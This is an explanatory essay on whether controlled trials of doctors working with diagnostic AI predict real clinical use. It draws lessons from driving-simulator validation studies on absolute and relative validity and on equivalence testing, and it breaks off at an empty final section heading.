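# Do Controlled Tests of Human-AI Teams Predict Real Use? Lessons from Driving Simulators

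## What the question is and what an answer must show

Before an AI system goes into ordinary work, its makers or buyers often test people working with it. For example, doctors diagnose written cases with an AI's help, and an evaluator compares their answers with those of doctors who worked without it. People then use the result to predict what will happen in clinics. That prediction is hard to check, because few researchers have measured the same kind of team both in a trial and in use. Driving research has a much longer record of such comparisons, with decades of studies on how people drive in simulators and on roads.

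Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy a diagnostic assistant based on one careful trial. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The assistant was a version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, instructed to present its own reasoning alongside the physician's and criticise both. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 percent. The other group averaged 75 percent without AI, then 82 percent after seeing its opinion and revising their answers. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

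Everett and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating, because the physicians read structured vignettes and saw no patients. The hospital might still conclude that its own doctors will diagnose seven to ten points better, which is more than the paper claims. Hospitals already face this kind of choice, and trial results differ. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The model shortened the time per case but did not change accuracy.

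### Teams, tests and real use

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, judged by their joint result. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use nearly the same definition and complain that AI researchers mostly compare an AI alone with a human alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* similarly argues that a clinic needs to know whether physicians with the AI outperform physicians without it. The AI's performance alone does not determine the team's. Everett and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the same cases in which physicians with an ordinary language model did not do significantly better than physicians without one, although the model alone had a median score of 92 percent.

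In a controlled test, the evaluator sets the task, the setting and the consequences. This is also called sandboxed evaluation, a name taken from computer security, where engineers run an untrusted program inside strict limits. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define an AI sandbox as a controlled, instrumented environment for testing AI at bounded risk, with ways to isolate the system, watch it, intervene and keep evidence. Many sandboxes have no people in them. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks, which score an AI's output on fixed questions, miss how people interpret that output and what they do with it.

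The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University, is building a sandbox that includes people. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes large remote panels whose members work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did. Software records whether they used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they returned to their old way of working. For comparison, scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios without people. Where the real task would be risky, panel members do a harmless substitute task.

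Schwartz and Waters call this evaluation "in situ", meaning in the place of use. That label seems generous, because FRAME and its sponsors still design the scenarios and a panel member who handles one badly has little to lose. The evaluation is a controlled test, but unlike a trial that requires everyone to use the AI, it can record when people choose not to use it.

Real use means using the system in ordinary work or life after its release, with real consequences. Some studies are hard to classify as either a controlled test or real use. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, researchers gave an AI adviser to health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The patients were real, but the workers followed a study procedure. They drafted a care plan, received the AI's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. On-site physicians also evaluated and treated the same patients.

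### Driving simulators and driving studies

A driving simulator lets a person work the controls of a car while a computer generates the road. Blana (1996), in *Driving Simulator Validation Studies*, traces the idea to military training in the Second World War; researchers began using simulators to study drivers in the early 1960s. They have since used them to test tunnels and road markings, navigation devices, and the effects of alcohol or fatigue. Simulators appeal to researchers because nobody gets hurt and the experimenter can repeat or change the conditions.

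Driving simulators vary widely in size and realism. The National Advanced Driving Simulator (2010), a laboratory at the University of Iowa, described several of its own. The smallest runs on two PCs, with a steering wheel and pedals that fit on a desk. A larger one has a real vehicle cab that stays still in front of a 135-degree view. In the largest, the cab sits inside a 24-foot dome with the scene projected all around it. The dome turns, tilts and moves around a 64-foot-square bay so that the driver feels braking and lane changes. It opened in 2001 and still has one of the world's largest motion bases, according to the Driving Safety Research Institute's *How UI research paved the way for driving simulators around the world* (2025). Simpler simulators are enough for some questions. The US Federal Highway Administration suggests that a desktop simulator could be used to show a road scene,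 and a high-fidelity one to estimate speeds.

Driving is a useful comparison because researchers have also measured the same task outside the simulator, with varying degrees of control. Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013), in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, distinguish three kinds of study:

- In an on-road experiment, people drive a real car along a route that the researcher has chosen, for minutes or hours, often with an observer aboard.
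- In a field operational test, people drive as they please for weeks or months in a car with some new system, such as a collision warning. Usually the system is off at first, to give a baseline, and then on.
- In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put recording equipment in people's own cars and give no instructions at all.

Naturalistic driving studies can be very large. The second Strategic Highway Research Program recorded more than 3,500 volunteers in six U.S. states, most of them for one to two years. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* lists about 35 million vehicle miles, 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. No naturalistic study of doctors using diagnostic assistants is that large.

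*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) found 44 studies that directly compared simulated and real driving. Blana's caution about the validation studies in her earlier review also applies to this literature. Most of those studies compared the simulator with an instrumented car, in which drivers knew they were being watched and were not in their own vehicle, so agreement between the two may only mean that one test resembles another.

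The comparison with AI is weak in some places. An ordinary car does not give advice, so a driver never has to decide whether to believe it. It also does not suddenly change version, whereas a hospital that buys an assistant now will probably get a newer model than the GPT-4 in the trial. A driving simulator imitates both the car and its surroundings, while an AI test can use the real AI and imitate only the work. Most people in driving studies have driven for years, but six of the 70 physicians had never used generative AI. Some driving research is closer to the AI case, particularly field tests of systems that warn or assist the driver.

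### Validity and fidelity

Researchers use "valid" in several senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard set of them to AI trials with human participants. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what the evaluator wants to measure, such as diagnostic reasoning rather than fluent writing. Internal validity is how well the evaluator can attribute a difference in results to the AI. External validity is how well the effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and times.

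The rise from 75 to 82 percent in the hospital's trial came from physicians revising their own answers, so a second look at the case might explain part of it. This is a doubt about internal validity. Physicians who saw the AI first had no second look and still scored 85 percent, so the doubt is probably small. But even without that doubt, the hospital would know only that the AI had helped those physicians with those cases.

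Simulator researchers distinguish physical fidelity from behavioural validity. Physical fidelity is how closely the test copies the look, motion and controls of the real setting. Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour in the test matches their behaviour in reality. It is absolute if the numbers themselves carry over, and relative if only the differences between conditions do. Doctors might accept an AI's advice far more readily in a mock-up of a hospital's record system than on the ward, even if the mock-up had every button in the right place. Blana reports that the researchers who first drew the distinction, around 1970, did not think the two had to go together. The question was not settled, however, since elsewhere in the same review she treats physical validity as a precondition for behavioural validity.

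### The argument from test to use

The hospital wants to get from a fact about a trial to a forecast about its own wards. Singh and colleagues hold that evidence from a sandbox supports a claim about deployment only through explicit assumptions, and the ones they list mostly concern the apparatus, such as its fidelity and what it can observe. For a team with people in it, the inference needs these premises:

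1. The measure carries over: a better score in the test goes with a correspondingly better result in real use.
2. The score holds for the particular people who will work with the AI.
3. Those people would take on the same tasks with the AI if they were free to choose.
4. Their motives are the same at work as in the test.
5. The AI fails as often in real use as in the test, and its failures are as expected.
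6. The AI, its users and the alternatives to it stay as they were.

Together with the trial result, these six claims imply that the team will do as well in real use as it did in the test, and the inference needs all six.

The choice of measure matters because a test score substitutes for the real outcome. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, two physicians graded each answer on the evidence it gave for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Whether the AI or the physician went first made no significant difference to the total score. On final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. A hospital choosing between the two arrangements therefore needs to know which part of the score corresponds to patient outcomes. Simulators can also differ physically from real driving. Blana notes that even the most advanced simulators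 of the 1990s could reproduce only limited acceleration, which alone might change how people brake or steer.

An average result may carry over to real use and still mislead about individuals. The hospital employs particular doctors, who may differ from the trial's participants, 97 percent of whom specialised in internal medicine. Marks also did not rise in every case in the trial. In the group that answered first and consulted the AI afterwards, marks for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Sometimes the decision concerns a single person, such as a driver who wants to keep a licence after an illness. The test then needs criterion validity, which means that each person's score must predict that person's later performance. Researchers usually check this with a correlation.

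Tests remove free choice by assigning tasks. The physicians had to consult the AI on every case. A doctor on a ward could save it for hard cases, use it when tired, or forget to use it, and each habit would produce a different set of cases and a different average result. About 95 percent of participants said afterwards that they would use the tool in their daily job, but this was only a stated intention. When further conversation with the AI was optional, a third of those who had answered first chose not to continue. Road research has the same problem. Carsten and colleagues give the example of elderly women driving in the dark. A researcher may wait a long time for them to do it, but asking them to do it may not show their natural behaviour.

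A separate premise must cover motives, since people may do the same task differently when the result has consequences. Blana cites a 1991 argument by Allen and colleagues that a simulator removes time pressure and the feeling of risk, so speed and accuracy may both differ from the road. They suggested paying participants in ways that would restore realistic trade-offs. For the physicians, a wrong answer about a patient on paper harmed nobody. A doctor might take less care for that reason, or more care knowing that colleagues will grade the answer.

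A test with few distinct cases will probably miss rare failures. The trial's 254 completed cases came from the same handful of vignettes. If the AI went badly wrong with a kind of patient who makes up one in a thousand, a random set of six cases would have about a 0.6 percent chance of including one. People who often see a system err will also check it differently from people who almost never do. In one American field test, a forward-collision warning sounded about once every 148 km. Carsten and colleagues point out that drivers' experience with such a system is likely to differ a good deal from their experience with one that gives continual feedback.

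Finally, a trial measures performance at one time, but the model, its users and the alternatives can all change. Kelly and colleagues list changes to the model during a study among the threats to its validity, and an interview study they cite found that researchers struggled with such changes. In a British trial of a system that held cars to the speed limit, most drivers never settled into a steady habit of overriding it. The physician trial compared the assistant with conventional resources, but 27 of the 70 physicians already used generative AI at least weekly. If the hospital's doctors already consult another chatbot, the gain from buying this one could be much smaller than the gain measured in the trial.

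The forecast needs all six premises to be true. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 percent. However, the hospital could make a weaker forecast, that its doctors will do better with the assistant than without it. This does not require a ten-point gain, so a premise could be somewhat false without changing the decision.

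## Absolute and relative validity

The hospital could forecast a score of 85 percent with the AI, a gain of ten points, or just some improvement, and each forecast depends on a different kind of match between the trial and real use. Simulator researchers have argued about these kinds of match since the early 1980s, mostly using terms from Gerard Blaauw's simulator experiment at the Institute for Perception TNO in the Netherlands.

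### Blaauw's distinction

A simulator in which everyone drives 10 km/h faster than they would on a real road lacks absolute validity for speed. It could still have relative validity if it correctly showed that drivers slow down in fog.

Blaauw (1982), in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, tested a fixed-base simulator, which does not move, for both kinds of validity. Experienced and inexperienced drivers drove along a straight road in the simulator and in an instrumented car. They had to control their speed and lane position, with instructions that either let them choose how accurate to be or required accuracy. Speed control in the simulator had good absolute and relative validity, but lane keeping had only relative validity. Blaauw's explanation was that drivers could easily perceive the car turning but, without motion, could not feel it drifting sideways.

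The lane-keeping result is clearest in lane-position variability, the standard deviation of a car's position across its lane. Blana reports that experienced drivers varied less than inexperienced ones, but still varied more in the simulator than in the real car. Blaauw also found that the simulator separated the two groups more clearly than the road did, which suggests that it preserved their order but exaggerated the difference between them.

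Other studies of TNO's simulators found different results for lane keeping. In a very similar comparison, *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, by Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp, found that lane keeping in the simulator differed from real driving in both relative and absolute terms. In 1995, Kappé and Korteling repeated the 1982 experiment on a newer TNO simulator, which used computer-generated images instead of a physical scale model. According to Blana, lane keeping in the simulator this time matched lane keeping on the road for both groups of drivers.

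### Same order or same size

Researchers disagree on what relative validity requires. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015) trace the disagreement in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance in fixed and moving base*. The weak form, from Blaauw, requires only that differences between conditions have the same order and direction in both settings. The strong form, which several later researchers used, also requires the differences to have the same size. Klüver and colleagues adopt the strong form and credit Wang and colleagues with clearly separating the two in 2010.

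The labels can mislead because papers define them differently. Blana defines absolute validity as differences between conditions being about the same size in the simulator as on the road, which Klüver and colleagues call relative validity. If every driver went 10 km/h faster in the simulator than on the road in every condition, the simulator would still be absolutely valid for speed under Blana's definition.

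Lioi, Portera and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Road Tunnel Behavioural Studies*, use another criterion. They accept relative validity when the gap between simulator and road has the same trend and sign at different measurement points. A consistent sign does not guarantee even the weak form. Suppose trucks pass two cameras at 76 and 70 km/h on the road, and at 67 and 69 km/h in the simulator. The simulated trucks are slower at both cameras, but they are faster at the second camera than at the first, while trucks on the road are faster at the first.

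### Offsets and interactions

A simple statistical model makes the definitions exact. It splits each result into five parts:

result = mean + setting + condition + (setting × condition) + error

The setting is either the test or real use. The conditions are what the evaluator compares, such as working without AI, with assistant A or with assistant B. The setting term is how far the average result in a setting lies above or below the overall mean, and the condition term is the same difference for a condition. The setting × condition term, or interaction, is what remains of the average for one condition in one setting after subtracting the overall mean, the setting term and the condition term. Error is chance variation between people and cases.

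If we subtract assistant A's average result in real use from its average in the test, the mean and the condition term cancel because they are the same in both settings. The remainder is the offset, which comes from the setting terms and is the same for every condition, plus any difference between the interaction terms. Absolute validity therefore requires both the setting term and the interaction to be near zero.

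Strong relative validity compares gains instead of scores. The gain in each setting is the result with assistant A minus the result without AI. The setting term cancels because it is in both results. The gain in the test can then differ from the gain in real use only through the interaction, so strong relative validity requires only that the interaction be near zero. Klüver and colleagues use these two criteria. Weak relative validity allows any interaction that does not reverse the order of two conditions.

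A setting term of zero is not enough for absolute validity. For example, if accuracy in three conditions is 60, 70 and 75 percent in the test and 65, 70 and 70 percent in real use, the averages match only because the test is 5 points too low in the first condition and 5 points too high in the third.

### What each kind of validity is good for

Suppose that doctors in a test are right in 60 percent of cases without AI, 70 percent with assistant A and 75 percent with assistant B. A hospital allows an assistant only if doctors are right in at least 70 percent of cases with it. In the test, A just meets this requirement and B exceeds it. The table gives three invented sets of results from real use.

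| Real use: no AI / A / B | Test minus real use | Is B better than A? | Gain from A and from B | Does either reach 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 60 / 65 | 10 / 10 / 10 | Yes, by 5 points | 10 and 15 points | No |
| 50 / 52 / 58 | 10 / 18 / 17 | Yes, by 6 points | 2 and 8 points | No |
| 50 / 58 / 55 | 10 / 12 / 20 | No, A is better by 3 points | 8 and 5 points | No |

If the real results are 50, 60 and 65 percent, every test score is ten points too high, so there is an offset but no interaction. The test has strong relative validity. The hospital chooses the better assistant and estimates both gains correctly, but its doctors fall short of the 70 percent that the rule requires. If the hospital knew the offset from earlier comparisons, it could subtract ten points from every test score and apply the rule correctly too.

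With 50, 52 and 58 percent, only the weak form holds. B is still the right choice, but the gain from A is a fifth of the gain measured in the test, and the gain from B is about half. A hospital that thought an assistant worth buying only if it added ten points would buy B after the test, but B would add only eight points in use.

If the figures are 50, 58 and 55 percent, even the weak form fails, and the hospital picks the worse assistant. This could happen if B gave long explanations that doctors had time to read in the test but not on a ward. Part of the ranking still carries over, because either assistant is better than none in both settings.

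A safety threshold is the hardest of these decisions to support with a test, because it depends on the actual value. Klüver and colleagues give the examples of how long drivers need to take over from an automated system and when a driver assistance system should intervene. A test without absolute validity can still support a threshold decision if the result is far enough from the threshold. If the rule had required only 55 percent, B would have met it in all three cases, though only just in the last.

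### Differences or ratios

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. If an assistant cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 percent in the test and from 40 to 20 percent in real use, it halves the errors in both settings, so the ratio carries over. The difference does not, because the assistant removes five errors per hundred cases in the test and twenty in real use. If errors in real use fell from 40 to 35 percent instead, only the difference would carry over.

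The odds ratio, which is the odds of an error with the assistant divided by the odds without it, gives a third answer. In the example with halved errors, it is 0.47 in the test and 0.38 in real use. All three calculations are correct, and the choice between them should depend on the decision being made. A hospital that wants to know how many patients it will spare from a wrong diagnosis needs the difference. If it already knows the error rate on its own wards, it can calculate the difference from a ratio that carries over from the test to real use. The weak form avoids the problem because the direction of the effect is the same on all three scales.

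Researchers often choose the scale for statistical reasons. Klüver and colleagues define relative validity as equal differences, but they took logarithms of their data to meet their model's assumptions. Equal differences between logarithms are equal ratios between the original values, so they tested whether the ratios were the same in simulated and real driving.

### Five simulators and one road

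Klüver and colleagues ran their study at Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, to find out whether simulators could test how much an in-car system distracts drivers. The 310 participants were mostly Daimler employees, with an average age of about 50. Each person drove either a real car on a German autobahn or one of five simulators, with 50 to 53 people in each setting. Two of the simulators were the same machine, which moved its cab along a 12.5-metre rail. In one version the cab faced across the rail, so it moved sideways, and in the other it faced along the rail. The other three simulators did not move.

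Everyone followed a car travelling at 90 km/h and tried to stay 50 metres behind it while doing 20 short tasks on the in-car system. There were four tasks of each of five kinds: tuning a radio, phoning a contact, choosing a point of interest, entering an address, and using a prototype function that the paper does not describe. The researchers measured how much the driver's lane position and time gap to the car in front varied, and how long each task took.

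They then compared each simulator with the road and calculated how much of the variance in the results came from the setting, the kind of job and the interaction between them. The table gives these shares as percentages, in that order. The small remainders are residual variance.

| Simulator | Lane-position variability | Variability of time gap | Time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, cab across the rail | 13.3 / 77.6 / 0.7 | 34.6 / 59.8 / 2.2 | 1.4 / 97.5 / 0.6 |
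| Moving, cab along the rail | 9.9 / 80.3 / 0.3 | 30.4 / 62.6 / 3.0 | 2.6 / 96.3 / 0.5 |
| Fixed, full car, 220° view | 46.3 / 46.5 / 2.0 | 57.1 / 39.0 / 1.5 | 2.3 / 96.5 / 0.7 |
| Fixed, full car, 82° view | 64.4 / 32.0 / 0.1 | 60.0 / 37.8 / 0.3 | 4.5 / 94.6 / 0.4 |
| Fixed, dashboard only, 83° view | 56.2 / 39.5 / 0.1 | 50.7 / 45.4 / 1.5 | 5.4 / 93.8 / 0.2 |

The interaction never accounts for more than about 3 percent, and Klüver and colleagues conclude that all five simulators had relative validity on all three measures. They firmly claim absolute validity only for lane-position variability in the moving simulator with the cab along the rail. They call it arguable for lane-position variability in the other moving version, and for time per job in three of the simulators. No simulator achieved it for the variability of the time gap, which was about twice as large in the fixed simulators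 as on the road. Traffic may explain part of that difference, because drivers on the real autobahn followed more closely, perhaps to stop other cars from cutting in.

This is good evidence that the broad pattern of distraction carried over. It is weaker evidence for strong relative validity, because the share of variance a factor explains also depends on how much the conditions differ. Entering an address took almost three times as long as phoning a contact, so the kind of job was bound to account for nearly all the variance in time. The shares also come from averages predicted by the researchers' model, so they leave out differences between individual drivers.

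The regression coefficients in the paper's appendix show differences between jobs that the small shares can hide. In the moving simulator with the cab along the rail, jobs took on average about 14 percent longer than on the road, but phoning took about 27 percent longer. For the variability of the time gap, the order of two jobs even reversed. On the road, the gap varied about 10 percent more with the prototype function than with entering an address, but in this simulator it varied about 9 percent less. Both differences are small and may be due to chance, but a designer choosing between two similar functions would be relying on differences of about this size.

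The test setting can also interact with characteristics of the participants. Age and gender made little difference to driving performance on the road and in the moving simulators. In the fixed simulators, older participants controlled the car less well than younger ones, and older women had particular difficulty. A study of age that used only fixed simulators would therefore have found a problem that hardly existed on the road.

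### Trucks, tunnels and trainees

Lioi and colleagues compared their simulator with ordinary driving, which few validation studies do. They rebuilt the Fréjus tunnel between Italy and France in a fixed simulator, where 15 people drove a car and 20 professional drivers drove a truck. They took speeds and lane positions in the real tunnel from its security cameras. The drivers on camera were on their own trips and had no instructions from an experimenter.

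Car speeds did not differ significantly between the simulator and the tunnel, but cars kept closer to the middle of the lane in the simulator. For trucks, lane position did not differ significantly, but speed did. At one camera, real trucks averaged 76.2 km/h and simulated trucks 67.4 km/h. Lioi and colleagues therefore claim absolute validity for car speed and truck position, and relative validity for car position and truck speed.

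The average truck passed that camera well over the tunnel's 70 km/h speed limit, but anyone who relied on the simulator would have concluded that it kept to the limit. The researchers suggest that real truck drivers were making up time lost at the border, which drivers in a simulator have no reason to do.

In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, Hanowski, Morgan and colleagues tested 65 trainee truck drivers at a college in Delaware. About half had done all their practice in real trucks, and the others had done 58 percent of it in a simulator. All the trainees were due to take the same driving tests, with the same scoring, in a real truck and in the simulator. In the road test, they left their lane an average of 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute in the truck. An evaluator who used the simulator rate to predict the truck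 rate would have predicted about two and a half times as many lane departures as occurred. A few drivers strongly influenced the average, including one who left the lane more than seven times a minute.

That gap was similar for both groups of trainees, but their scores for reversing and parking show a large interaction between training method and test setting. In the real truck, the groups scored almost the same, 96.7 percent after conventional training and 96.5 percent after simulator training. In the simulator, the simulator-trained group scored nearly 19 points higher, with 79.9 percent against 61.1 percent. The truck test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since both groups were close to full marks. A more obvious explanation is that people do better on equipment they have practised with. An evaluator who compares two courses in using an AI should expect the same effect if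 only one course takes place on the test platform.

### No significant difference

Many claims of absolute validity rest on a statistical test that found no significant difference between simulator and road. Such a test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. With few data, even a large difference may not be surprising, so a small, noisy study is more likely to "validate" its simulator than a large, precise one. In the tunnel study, cars at the last camera averaged 57.0 km/h on the road and 53.4 km/h in the simulator, but with only 15 simulated cars, the difference was not statistically significant.

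Blana reports that Harms found both relative and absolute validity for speed in a simulator at the Swedish institute VTI in 1993. The p-value for the difference between simulator and road was just above 0.06, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. In a slightly larger sample, the same gap would have been statistically significant, and the simulator would not have counted as absolutely valid. Blana also objects that researchers claim absolute validity without stating how close the numbers must be, which makes the claim arbitrary.

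A drug study shows how the same problem affects relative validity. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) gave each of 24 drivers a placebo, 10 mg of dronabinol and 20 mg of dronabinol on separate days. Dronabinol is a medicine containing the main active compound of cannabis. Neither the drivers nor the researchers knew which treatment was given on which day. Each time, the driver drove on a motorway for about an hour and a half with an instructor aboard and then drove in a fixed simulator.

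| Measure and setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-position variability, road (cm) | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Lane-position variability, simulator (cm) | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Delay in following speed changes, road (s) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Delay in following speed changes, simulator (s) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Lane-position variability rose with the dose in both settings, and neither the setting nor the interaction between dose and setting was significant. Both doses had a significant effect on the road, but only the higher dose did in the simulator, because individual drivers differed more there. A researcher with only the simulator might have wrongly reported that the lower dose, 10 mg, does not impair lane keeping. In the simulator, that dose increased variability by an estimated 0.9 cm, and the published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval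 from about −1.1 to 2.8 cm. That range includes both no effect and an effect twice the 1.4 cm measured on the road.

The delays count more strongly against the rule that no significant interaction means relative validity. The lower dose lengthened the delay by 0.95 seconds on the road, where it had a larger effect than the higher dose, and by 0.12 seconds in the simulator, where it had a smaller one. These averages don't meet even the weak form of relative validity, yet the test for an interaction was not significant (p = 0.40). Veldstra and colleagues sensibly ignored the rule here and concluded that the delays did not correspond. Differences between the two car-following tasks may partly explain the mismatch. For example, the car in front changed speed faster in the simulator.

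They also warn that a non-significant result may just reflect a small sample, so they accept absolute validity only if the difference is non-significant and the effect size, here the partial share of variance due to the setting, is no more than about 0.01. Lane-position variability passed, with 0.008. They also claim absolute validity for coherence, which measures how closely the driver's speed changes matched those of the car in front, but their table gives it an effect size of 0.19, so it should have failed. Even when researchers apply the rule correctly, they can still wrongly accept absolute validity, because an estimate from a small sample can be close to zero by luck.

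### Showing that two results are close enough

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap between the controlled test and real use that would not matter for the decision. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large, in one direction or the other. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, usually at the 5 percent level. If both directions are rejected, the researcher can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap fits inside the margin.

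Suppose the hospital measures the gain from an assistant in a trial and again on its wards, and decides beforehand that a discrepancy of up to three points is acceptable. The measured gain turns out to be one point larger in the trial. What the hospital may conclude depends on the precision of that figure:

- If the standard error is 4 points, the 90 percent interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6. The discrepancy is not significant, but the hospital has not shown that the gains are equivalent. It has learned very little.
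- If the standard error is 1 point, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 and fits inside the margin. The gains are equivalent for the hospital's purposes.
- If the standard error is 0.4 points, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. The gains are significantly different and also equivalent, because the discrepancy is real but too small to matter.

The same test works for absolute validity if the hospital compares scores instead of gains. The margin should depend on the smallest gain that would justify buying the assistant. If the trial showed a gain of ten points and the hospital would still buy the assistant for a gain of five, it can tolerate a shortfall of five points. A larger gain on the wards than in the trial would do no harm, so of the two one-sided tests, the hospital needs only the one for a shortfall. The hospital has to set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it could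 easily choose one that the result meets.

Showing that two gains are equivalent takes far more data than detecting one gain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, a trial needs about 350 independent cases with the AI and 350 without. Showing that the gain on the wards is within three percentage points of the gain in the trial takes about 9,000 cases with the AI and 9,000 without in each setting, even if the two gains are identical. With a margin of five points, it still takes about 3,200 cases per group. Part of the reason is that the hospital is comparing two differences, each with its own error.

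None of the simulator studies described here tested equivalence between simulator and road in this way. Veldstra and colleagues use the term "equivalence test", but for comparing the drug's effect with that of alcohol.

### The record across studies

Wynne and colleagues systematically reviewed 44 studies. In about half, the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in one third its results were not valid. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid. The reviewers also criticize many studies for reporting too little about the simulated road, the statistics and any earlier validation of the simulator.

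For speed alone, the record looks somewhat better. In *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) classify 16 earlier studies by validity, in many cases inferring it from the published data. They count 11 with relative validity, four without it and one unclear. Only one had full absolute validity, and two more had it in part. Their own study also found relative but not absolute validity. Sixteen people drove a route near The Hague twice in real cars and twice in a simulator, finding their way with a paper map or a navigation system and holding phone conversations. These tasks changed speed in the same direction in both settings, but the speeds themselves did not match.

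These tallies are only a rough guide to how often simulator results hold in real driving. The researchers define relative validity differently, and small samples may partly explain many of the favourable verdicts. The tallies also count whole studies, but a simulator can be valid for one measure or set of conditions and not for another. In the tunnel study, for example, the verdicts for cars and trucks were opposite. Blana found the TNO results so contradictory that a verdict on that simulator could apply only to similar studies using the same measures.

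Taken strictly, this would mean validating every simulator separately for every task. Knapper and colleagues point out that doing so would remove most of a simulator's advantages in cost and safety. Similarly, once the hospital has measured its doctors on the wards precisely enough to validate the trial, it no longer needs the trial to decide about that assistant. Validating the trial would be worthwhile only if the hospital could use the measured offset and interaction to interpret a trial of the next assistant.

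## Whether a more realistic test predicts better

Because such validation is expensive, evaluators usually judge a test by how closely it resembles real use, assuming that a closer copy predicts better. If that were true, the hospital could improve its forecast by paying for a more realistic copy of the ward. The review by Wynne and colleagues is evidence against this assumption, but it combines many kinds of realism and many driving tasks. Studies that changed one feature at a time provide clearer evidence.

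### The cues a driver uses

Drivers steer mostly by sight, which shows them where the car is in its lane and which way it is pointing. They also sense acceleration and turning through the inner ear, and feel the seat push against their body and the steering wheel resist their hands. A fixed simulator can reproduce the view and some of the steering feel, but not the motion.

Losing the feel of motion matters most when the driver looks away from the road. The tasks in the study by Klüver and colleagues made drivers do this repeatedly. A driver who looks down in a real car can still feel it move, but one who looks down in a fixed simulator has little information left to steer by. The regression results imply that lane-position variability was 30 to 44 percent higher in the three fixed simulators than on the road, and within about 10 percent of the road value in the two moving versions.

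*Comparison of driver performance on-road and in a low-cost simulator* (Reed and Green, 1999) compared how six men and six women drove on a freeway and in a fixed simulator, where they occasionally dialled simulated phone calls in both settings. Even when drivers weren't dialling, their lane position varied about twice as much in the simulator (36 cm) as on the road (16.5 cm). Dialling increased the car's average sideways speed by 43 percent on the road and 158 percent in the simulator. Speed control, which depends less on feeling the car drift, was comparable in the two settings.

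Reed and Green conclude that the simulator had good relative validity for the effect of the phone task. This is true only in the weak sense that dialling made steering worse in both settings. Anyone who used the simulator's percentage to estimate the effect on the road would have overestimated it nearly fourfold.

### More motion, wider views and sharper images

Most of the studies that Klüver and colleagues review found that adding motion improved driving. For example, drivers left their lane less often and braked more realistically. However, a simulator can also make people drive better than they do on the road, which makes it no more valid than one that makes them drive worse.

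Full motion in a simulator is not always best. Klüver and colleagues cite two 2009 studies in which sideways motion worked better when scaled to 60–70 percent of its real size. Pretto and colleagues found that people drove better than with full motion, and Feenstra and colleagues found that the drive felt more real.

The Daimler simulator had a similar problem, because more than doubling the sideways motion brought lane keeping no closer to real driving. With the cab across the rail, the simulator reproduced sideways motion at 70 percent of its real size, and lane-position variability was about 10 percent lower than on the road. With the cab along the rail, it reproduced only 30 percent, and variability was about 10 percent higher than on the road. Klüver and colleagues suggest that the stronger motion may have exaggerated the cues, or that real traffic made lane keeping harder on the road.

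The benefit of a wider view also depends on the task. According to studies in the same review, people need a view of about 40 to 60 degrees to judge speed properly, and a wider one does not help. For lane keeping, 150 degrees was better than 50. In a slalom, widening the view from 45 degrees to 90 or 118 made no difference. A wider view helped in Daimler's fixed simulators, but less than motion did. In two that differed only in their view, lane position varied 30 percent more than on the road with 220 degrees and 44 percent more with 82 degrees.

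Putting the driver in a complete car did not improve the simulator's predictions. Daimler's dashboard-only simulator had a view about as wide as the 82-degree simulator's, and its lane-position variability was 36 percent higher than on the road. It also used different screens and software modelled on an older car, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the complete car.

More detailed images made no important difference in Reed and Green's study, in which drivers used both a fairly detailed colour scene and a monochrome night scene that showed only the markings at the road's edge. Those markings are most of what a driver needs to stay in lane. A study of how early drivers can read a road sign would need more detail.

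### People who struggle with the simulator

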